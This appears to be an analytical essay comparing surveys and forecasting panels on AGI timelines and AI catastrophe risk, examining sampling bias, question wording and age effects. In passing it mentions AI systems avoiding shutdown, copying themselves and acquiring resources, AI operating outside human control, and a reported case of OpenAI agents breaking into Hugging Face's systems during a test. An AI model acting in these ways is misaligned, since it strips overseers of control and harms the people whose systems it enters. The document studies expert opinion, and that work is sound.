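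In a small survey from October 2026, the technology publication Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers about superintelligence and AGI, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It defined superintelligence as a system well beyond the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Among respondents, 5.9% said superintelligence already existed, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25 years. It defined AGI as matching a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, and 22.3% said AGI already existed while another 43.7% expected it within five years.

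Those AGI answers are far earlier than 2042, but they are for an easier target, because Cybernews did not require machines to do every task or to do it more cheaply than people. With 103 respondents, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points even for a random sample, and nothing suggests that this sample was random. Still, the result shows that an estimate from December 2024 may no longer reflect what researchers think.

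### What the risk figure covers

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the 2023 round all made roughly the same claim, that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. But the question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment.

The median answer to this question doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but opinion probably changed only slightly. Respondents favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when the share choosing 10% rises by a few percentage points. AI Impacts uses three versions of the question: one has no time limit, one specifies that people lose control of AI, and one covers only the next hundred years. In 2023 the shares who gave at least 10% were 47%, 51% and 41% respectively, or about 47% when weighted by the number of respondents to each version.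 In 2024 the pooled share was 51%, according to Portfolio.hu.

The answers to these versions also show that the exact numbers are not very reliable. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second version should get a lower probability than the first, but in 2023 it got a slightly higher one. The difference in the shares is small enough to be chance, yet the medians of 10% and 5% would look like a serious disagreement if they came from two countries or two age groups.

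The 26% of respondents who gave a probability of at least 25% raised the mean to 18.3%. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

Researchers disagree about the best pace of development. In 2024, 34% said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% said slower and 29% chose the current speed. The share preferring "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9% in a year, but the total preferring slower progress did not rise, so the change happened among people who already wanted to slow down.

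Extinction is also not most researchers' main concern. In the 2024 round, 83% thought that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals. Portfolio.hu mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. A researcher can give a 10% chance of disaster when asked for a number without ever raising the subject unprompted.

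### Where researchers studied

Researchers' forecasts differ most clearly by region. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. The figures usually quoted for 2016 are 30 years for the Asian group and 74 for the North American group. In 2023, the Asian group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined.

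The 44-year gap in 2016 and the 11-year gap in 2023 are not directly comparable, because the first compares Asia with North America alone and the second compares Asia with Europe, North America and other regions combined. The whole sample's forecast wait also shortened, from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023, which left less room for disagreement. The direction of the difference was the same in all three rounds.

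Researchers' forecasts in 2023 differed more by the wording of the question than by where they went to university. The regional difference was 11 years, compared with 17 years between the two ways of asking about HLMI and 69 years between asking about tasks and asking about occupations.

The region where researchers earned their undergraduate degrees roughly indicates where they grew up, but is a poor guide to where they live now. A researcher with a degree from Beijing who has worked in California for twenty years counts as Asian. A daughter of Korean immigrants counts as North American if she studied in Boston, as does an Indian citizen with a degree from Toronto. The result therefore can't show that living in Asia makes people expect HLMI sooner, or that Asian governments and companies plan on earlier dates. "Asia" also covers countries with very different universities and industries.

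Culture may be one reason for the gap, since people may learn attitudes to technology at school and keep them when they move. But the groups may also differ in age, field of research or type of employer. If people who studied in Asia were mostly younger, for example, the regional difference could partly be an age difference. Comparing people of the same age and field from each region would help to separate these explanations.

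People who studied in Asia gave earlier dates, but they were not less concerned about the risks. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the project, says that they also gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

### Career stage and age

Grace and colleagues divided respondents to the 2023 survey into four groups by time in the field and, separately, into four by citation count. Neither measure made a significant difference to when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Seniority also had little effect on the probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes. The 2016 round is usually described in similar terms, with region predicting respondents' HLMI dates but seniority not.

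This is further evidence against the strong version of the Maes-Garreau law, under which researchers twenty years further into their careers should predict waits about twenty years shorter. But the test was weak, because the comparison by time in the field covered only 208 people, against 1,609 for the comparison by region. If individual predictions have a standard deviation of 40 years, the margin of error on the difference between the newest group (65 people) and the most experienced (59 people) would be about 14 years, and a difference as large as the regional one could easily have gone undetected.

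Time in the field is also an imperfect proxy for age. The two should usually rise together, but a physicist who moves into AI at 50 has less experience in the field than a 35-year-old who began a doctorate in it at 22. A fear of death, if it influences predictions at all, would depend on age rather than experience.

A more basic obstacle is that few older AI researchers are available to survey. In one 2025 survey of AI researchers, 59.5% of respondents were aged 26 to 35 and about 3% were over 55. If the 2024 survey had the same age profile, about 47 of its 1,580 respondents would be over 55, including about six of the 208 people in the seniority comparison. With 47 respondents, the margin of error on a simple percentage is 14 points, and it would be larger for questions that AI Impacts puts to only some respondents.

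Those few are also unusual, since someone who still publishes at a leading machine-learning conference at 65 has kept up with a field whose methods have changed greatly since they were a student. Colleagues of the same age who lost faith in AI, moved into management or retired would not have been invited. Highly cited researchers also replied at only 69% of the usual rate. Agreement between older and younger authors would therefore be weak evidence of how ageing affects people's views.

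To study age properly, a pollster would have to invite a much larger share of older researchers than of younger ones, look for them outside the recent conference lists, and record each respondent's year of birth. Following the same people across survey rounds would also help separate age effects from cohort effects.

### Familiarity with safety research

How much someone has read about AI risk may matter more than how long they have worked in AI. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into two camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend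 to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

Grace and colleagues found something similar in their larger sample, where people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. The arguments may persuade those who study them, or people who were already worried may have looked for the arguments while people who thought the idea silly never learned the vocabulary. A single survey can't separate these explanations, but an experiment could do so by giving randomly chosen researchers the arguments to read.

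In 2023, respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample.

Support for safety research seems to have grown before the recent chatbots appeared. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 and found that 68% wanted the field to give AI safety more priority, compared with 47% in 2016. AI Impacts found similar shares of 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because Zhang and colleagues defined safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, which few engineers would oppose. On average, their respondents said they were moderately familiar with AI safety.

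### Who answers the survey

The most common criticism of the AI Impacts surveys is that most invitees don't reply. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who are unconcerned about AI may never have opened the 2023 survey, and that they would have answered differently. The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, which fell to 10% in 2024.

Grace replies that these response rates are normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but predicted only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A normal rate does not rule out bias. To attract people with no special interest in the subject, AI Impacts paid respondents $50 each in 2023 and sent several reminders.

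The invitation said that the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Grace argues that few people could have declined because they disliked questions about extinction, since most did not know those questions were coming. Of those who started, 95% finished, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. She also calculated that, in 2023, the median answer would still have been 5% even if the 5% who dropped out and the 5% who skipped an extinction question had been the least worried people in the sample.

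That calculation would not support the newer figure, because only 51% of respondents in 2024 gave a probability of at least 10%. Removing a small excess of worried people would bring the median below 10%. If people who see a risk of at least 10% were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be 34%. The safest conclusion from the series is that the typical researcher who publishes at these venues puts the risk at around 5% or somewhat more, and that the apparent doubling is uncertain.

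Grace concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part. But only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which roughly caps the number of safety researchers among them. Her best evidence is the group who had hardly thought about the subject and still gave a median of 5%, since they had little reason to use the survey to promote a cause. But they did agree to spend a quarter of an hour on the future of AI, which a researcher who considers all such speculation a waste of time might not have done.

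Other surveys give mixed support to the idea that worried people are more likely to reply. If they are, surveys with higher response rates would tend to have lower medians. The 2016 round had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 round but the same median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 524 of 2,652 people replied (20%), and the median for a similar question was only 2%, which fits the idea. But the surveys also differed in year and sample, so the comparison is inconclusive.

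For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about random samples of respondents and non-respondents. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. They tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of either group, so their underrepresentation can't have changed the totals much. People in Asia replied at 84% of the usual rate. Grace's FAQ applies the same figure to people who studied in Asia, which is not quite the same group. Correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would make the estimated HLMI date roughly a year earlier and raise the estimate of risk slightly.

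Surveys of AI researchers may also be biased because people who doubt that AI has much of a future are less likely to make a career of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this among the limitations of expert surveys, since the people who qualify as experts may be too optimistic about what their field can achieve. Any such bias would not show up in the response rate, and it would remain even if every AI researcher replied.

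### Researchers at the leading companies

The people building the most advanced systems are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts surveys. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and the leading companies now publish less at the venues it uses. Researchers in industry were also less likely to reply. In 2023, their share of respondents was 61% of their share of non-respondents.

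Surveys that leave out company researchers probably produce later forecasts. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Both groups saw a danger, and 20 of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

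Twenty-five hand-picked interviews cannot show how large the difference is. Company researchers also have their own reasons to expect rapid progress. They see unreleased systems, they chose to join companies that promise to build AGI, and many will profit if investors believe AGI is close.

Adding company researchers to the survey would change the headline date only slightly. Suppose they ought to make up 5% of the sample, none of them replied, and all of them are certain that HLMI will arrive by 2042. Including them would raise the average probability for that year from 50% to 52.5%. Readers can therefore learn little from a profession-wide average about the views of a small group within the profession, however well informed that group may be.

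## Forecasting panels and surveys of other experts and officials

AI Impacts surveys thousands of published researchers every year or so. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, sends new questions to the same group every month. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) started in June 2025 and should run for three years. The panel has more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and about 1,400 members of the public.

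LEAP defines expertise more broadly than AI Impacts does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts who answered the second set of questions: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. More than half were economists or policy researchers, whom AI Impacts would not invite unless they had also published at an AI conference.

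Panellists give probabilities and ranges as well as best guesses, which makes it possible to split the variation in their forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each part accounted for roughly half of the total. A survey that recorded only one best guess per expert would miss the first half. It also found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

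### When the panel expects AGI

In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Institute asked panellists for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked them to assume that this would happen and estimate the year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. This definition leaves out manual work, which AI Impacts includes in HLMI, but requires AI to beat very good professionals instead of ordinary workers. A footnote sets a slightly different threshold, requiring AI to beat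 top human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming that they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that the panel will agree this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it won't. Someone who gave the median answer to every question would be giving an overall chance of 40% by 2050. If that chance rises in a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 answers, it reaches 50% in about 2057.

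The panellists were also predicting their colleagues' opinions. Someone who thinks AGI will exist in 2040 might answer 2045 to give sceptics time to concede. Asking for such predictions means the Institute doesn't have to devise a test for AGI, but the answers are easy to misreport. Experts estimated what share of panellists would call AI progress "rapid", and in its first LEAP report the Institute presented that share as the probability that progress would be rapid. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would have appeared to give rapid progress a 23% chance. The Institute changed the wording in November 2025 after readers objected.

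The Institute's summary gives no AGI date for the public, but it compares the three groups' forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The public was also less hopeful, with 42% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

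Even the experts may be underestimating how fast AI is improving. When the survey opened, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took people about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. That was more than four fifths of the expected rise, with over seven months of the year left.

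LEAP's main advantage over a one-off poll is that it can ask the same people again. In 2025 and 2026 it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. This small shift looks like a period effect, since nine months is too short for ageing to matter much. The second answer was within one level of the first for 74% of people, more than one level higher for 15% and more than one level lower for 11%.

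### The panel's forecasts of catastrophe

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered the risk of a global catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. That would be over 800 million deaths, but still far short of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI causes such a catastrophe under two scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

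| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts' forecast of risk depends heavily on how fast they expect AI to progress. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one. The summary gives no single figure that averages over the scenarios, so the right-hand column is the relevant one for a reader who thinks rapid progress is likely.

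Rapid progress could also lengthen lives. The tenth wave covered benefits, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists a ten-year increase in life expectancy among the possible gains. Either outcome would change people's chances of living to see superintelligence.

### The 2022 tournament and its sequel

The Institute had already used the 10% threshold in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to its report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other dangers made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and revised them over several months. The organisers offered prizes for both accuracy and persuasive explanations.

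In the tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. Everyone answered the same questions at the same time, so neither wording nor timing can explain the eightfold gap on extinction. The tournament therefore shows how much the choice of participants matters better than any comparison between separate surveys does.

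About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as one of its main priorities, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Superforecasters may have a bias of their own, because they earned their reputation on questions about the next year or so, where predicting no drastic change is usually right. Individual estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction also varied enormously. Even excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

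Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. The Institute then tried a more intensive version with 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other.

The sceptics and the worried group largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Their forecasts of harm were also much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI could cause serious harm and how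 severe that harm could be.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 25% chance that a warning sign appears by 2030. If they would raise their estimate to 26% on seeing it, they should lower it to 18% if it does not appear, since the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20%. A good crux would, on average, bring the two sides closer together.

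One of the best near-term cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' answers implied that settling this would narrow the gap between the worried group and the sceptics by only about one percentage point out of twenty. The two groups could therefore agree on what happened up to 2030 and still disagree about the danger.

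In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published an assessment of the tournament's near-term accuracy. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. People with better short-term records also did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk, so the results so far don't show which side is right about 2100.

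### Leaders in AI safety

The 2026 Summit on Existential Security was a small, invitation-only meeting for people leading work on AI safety and other existential risks. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

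The summit's question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another did not count as disempowerment any future in which reflective human preferences still had a major influence, even if people as they exist today were gone.

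The attendees' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Half of them named a year from 2031 to 2036, and nobody named one after 2045. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than human workers. That includes manual jobs, and several people said they would have given earlier dates for computer work alone. LEAP's date is 17 years later, even though its definition excludes manual work, which should have made the date earlier. LEAP's definition is stricter in other ways, especially in comparing AI with top professionals and requiring most of the panel to agree.

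Selection probably explains much of the rest, since few people who think AGI is a century away become leaders in AI safety. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen people partly for their views, given them influential memos to read and then polled them. An organiser agreed that an event about existential risk selects for such beliefs, but thought many attendees had answered before reading the memos.

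People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. Even if the 59 people were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.48 to 0.01. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

### National security officials

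People with government experience do not necessarily expect later dates. Between April and July 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policy experts, of whom 87% had worked for the US government. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a median date of 2032 for "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median date for the transition to systems that significantly surpass people in all domains was 2038, though twenty respondents said it would never happen.

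The officials' dates are close to those of the safety leaders, perhaps partly because of how the officials were recruited. The think tank sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. It received support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Almost all respondents (93%) had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey can't show what a typical general or diplomat thinks, because its sample, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge, probably over-represents people who consider AI an important policy issue.

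The survey asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each event. Two people answered in reverse order, and another 17 gave years that made no sense in either order. For those 17, the analysts kept the middle date, so the medians include forecasts from people who may have misunderstood the question.

The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes the survey's lead author as saying that respondents were "very confident" this would happen, but a median of 33% means that most thought it less likely than not. The phrase "outside human control" is also vague, and could mean anything from one escaped program to a global takeover. The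 survey closed just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, which some people might count as AI operating outside human control.

Estimates fell sharply when the question specified deaths. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050. Most put the chance of extinction within the next 50 years below 1%. The same group can therefore appear alarmed about losing control of AI but fairly relaxed about extinction.

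Among the 56 respondents who gave definite answers to both questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. That is about 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both questions, so their estimate could be slightly above or below their limit. On the question about acceptable risk, 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

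### What counts as a catastrophe

The widest definition of catastrophe comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of 272 AI experts in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see the others' responses and then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks, each rating only those within their expertise.

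A catastrophe in this study meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical safety measures, five risks stayed above 10%.

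These probabilities are not estimates of extinction. They can't be added together, because one disaster could fall under several headings. They are means, while most of the other groups' figures in the table are medians.

| Group | Outcome | By | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Delphi experts | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
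| National security group | AI kills over 10 million people | 2050 | 26% of people gave 10% or more |
| LEAP experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% or 10% (medians, slow or rapid progress) |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% (median) |

In the first five rows, the outcomes become more severe and the probabilities mostly fall, as they should. The summit attendees, however, gave the most severe outcomes in the table a higher probability than the Delphi experts gave to a loss of $100 billion, although the summit's question covered more causes and about 70 more years.

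Estimates depend on how harm is defined, even when the deadline is the same. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing about 800 million people by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Their own figure of 21.5% is about 60 times the top of that range. But the definition may not explain the whole difference. LEAP's experts gave at most a 25% chance to an AI-driven harm event by 2031, although fifty deaths would qualify. The Delphi experts gave a similar probability to a single category of risk with a far higher death threshold. They may have been more worried, or they may have been thinking mainly of harm to democracy and other institutions, which LEAP's question did not count.

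### Academics and the public

In LEAP, the public thought serious harm less likely than the experts did. The median member of the public gave a 35% chance to the harm event in the table's first row, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. A German study suggests the opposite. Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University asked 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany and the Netherlands, and 1,110 members of the German public to rate scenarios for the next ten years. Each person saw a random selection of the 71 scenarios, which ranged from AI tutors to machines that destroy humanity.

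On average, the experts rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The exceptions were the bleakest scenarios. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, reports that the public had high expectations of existential threats and a loss of human control, while the experts thought these highly unlikely. In the experts' overall judgments of a scenario, expected benefits counted about three times as much as risks, whereas risks carried much more weight for the public.

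The two studies conflict less than they appear to. LEAP participants estimated the probability of an event that a software failure in a power grid could cause, and people who know about AI can think of many such failures. Participants in the German study quickly rated scenarios that included the end of humanity, so their answers reflect immediate reactions more than considered forecasts. The German data are also from early 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and opinion in both groups may have changed since.

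The academics' confidence is another sign that expert opinion on extinction depends heavily on which experts are asked. A journalist could quote the German academics for a reassuring view or the summit attendees for an alarming one.

### Missing ages

These surveys show much less about age than about profession. The Institute's summaries of LEAP's eighth and ninth waves compare experts, superforecasters and the public, but not older and younger panellists. The published summit results give no ages, and the main estimates from Saeri and colleagues combine all the experts who rated each risk. The German study's public sample reflected the population's mix of ages, but Petrova reports no results by age.

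The national security survey comes closest, because it asked about length of government service. The median was ten years among those who had served, and nearly a quarter had served for at least twenty, so those officials were probably in their forties or older. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not break down the forecasts of AGI or catastrophe by length of service. About 22 people expected AGI after 2035 or not at all, and about 23 had served for twenty years or more. These could be almost entirely the same people, or the long-serving officials could have given the same dates as everyone else.

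## Polls of the public by age

Pollsters surveying the public usually record people's ages but rarely ask when superintelligence will arrive. One exception is *When Will AI Transform Society?*, for which Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked adults in Sweden whether and when they expected it. They drew a random sample of 4,046 people in 2024, invited them to answer online, and after several reminders posted a paper questionnaire to those who had not replied. They received 1,026 completed responses, a response rate of 25.4%. People interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, but the paper version should at least have reached some older people who avoid web surveys.

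### Who expects superintelligence

Fors Connolly and colleagues asked whether AI development would lead to "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control". About a third of respondents (33.9%) said it would, and they then chose a period. Of all respondents, 9.5% expected such machines within ten years, 13.7% in 11 to 20 years and 10.8% later than that. Among those who expected them, the median estimate was about fifteen years away, around 2039.

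The question covers both whether superintelligence will arrive and whether it will be dangerous. Someone who expects superintelligence but thinks people will keep control of it has to answer "will not", so the share who expect superintelligence of any kind could be well above a third. Oddly, only 28.4% expected computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as people. These answers could be consistent, since a superintelligence might still be bad at some jobs, such as nursing, but they resemble those of the AI researchers who put the automation of all occupations decades after the automation of all tasks.

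Among the roughly 320 people who gave a date for superintelligence, older people tended to expect it sooner. The correlation between age and expected wait was −0.19, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.29 to −0.08. This is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak, with age accounting for less than 4% of the variation in how people ranked. Older respondents also rated their own knowledge of AI lower, and people who claimed less knowledge expected superintelligence sooner. Adjusting for self-rated knowledge with the published correlations weakens the correlation with age to about −0.15, so most of the age difference remains.

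Older Swedes' tendency to name earlier dates resembles the Maes-Garreau law, but Kelly's law concerns technologies that people hope for, and the Swedish correlations were largest for feared ones (−0.19 for uncontrollable superintelligence and −0.13 for mass unemployment). The correlations for medical breakthroughs (−0.07) and higher living standards (−0.04) were not statistically significant. If older Swedes moved dates forward because they wanted to live long enough to benefit, the effect should be largest for medicine, although most respondents expected medical breakthroughs within ten years, which left less room for the ages to differ. Kelly's other explanation, that people struggle to picture the world after their own death, fits the pattern slightly better because it also applies to unwelcome technologies.

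The correlation also leaves out the two thirds of respondents who said uncontrollable superintelligence would never come, and older people may be over-represented among them. Fors Connolly and colleagues used a statistical model to sort respondents into optimists, ambivalents and sceptics by their pattern of answers. In the model, optimists had an 11% chance of expecting uncontrollable superintelligence, compared with 65% for ambivalents. Older people were more likely to be optimists rather than ambivalents, although the overall effect of age fell just short of statistical significance.

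Leaving out people who answer "never" can reverse the conclusion about which age group expects superintelligence sooner. Suppose that 40% of young adults expect superintelligence, and 30% of those expect it within ten years. Among pensioners, only 25% expect it, but 40% of those expect it within ten years. The pensioners who expect superintelligence have shorter timelines than the young adults who do, yet 12% of all young adults expect it within ten years, compared with 10% of all pensioners.

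The correlation also doesn't show who expects to live to see superintelligence. A 75-year-old who answers "16 to 20 years" has a shorter timeline than a 30-year-old who answers "more than 20 years", but is much less likely to be alive when the predicted time comes.

American polls have more often asked whether machines will surpass people at all. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 adults from an online panel. It modelled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education and party, then weighted the results to match the adult population. It estimated that 67% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would ultimately become more intelligent than people, and that 15% thought it not at all likely. Older adults were substantially more sceptical than younger ones. Together with the Swedish result, this suggests that older people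 may be less likely to expect such machines, but that those who do may expect them slightly sooner. This is only a hypothesis, because the two surveys differ in country, year and wording.

When the polling company YouGov asked 2,177 Americans in February and March 2026 whether any technology would become more intelligent than people, 19% said one already had, 46% said it was likely eventually and 23% said it was unlikely. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 20% said it had already happened and 54% thought it likely. The combined 65% of all respondents who said "already" or "likely" is close to the 67% Rethink Priorities found three years earlier, but this may be a coincidence, because Rethink Priorities asked only about AI and did not offer "already" as an answer. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run comparable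 opinion data on AI are rare.

It is unclear what people mean by "more intelligent." In July 2026, 33% of Americans told YouGov that AI could think better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. More rated AI better than people at questions of fact than rated it worse (44% to 18%), but more rated it worse than better at questions that require creativity (37% to 25%). Some answers also reflected politics, as Democrats and Republicans were both much more likely to say AI was smarter than members of the other party than to say it was smarter than members of their own.

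Americans expected AI to improve little relative to professionals over the next ten years. In a poll that ran from 31 March to 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked how AI compares with professionals at 22 activities now and how it will compare in a decade. For creating software, 34% rated AI better than professionals today and 37% expected it to be better in a decade. The share rose from 26% to 28% for scientific research and fell from 47% to 45% for translation. The largest increase was for diagnosing medical conditions, from 22% to 31%, followed by driving, from 14% to 22%.

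People who expected superintelligence by 2036 would have answered very differently. But Public First, a London research firm, found that 55% of Americans believed AI would reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s. The public seems to give earlier dates when asked about "intelligence" in general than when asked about a list of jobs.

### Fear of extinction

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September after weeks of news about rogue AI agents, found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

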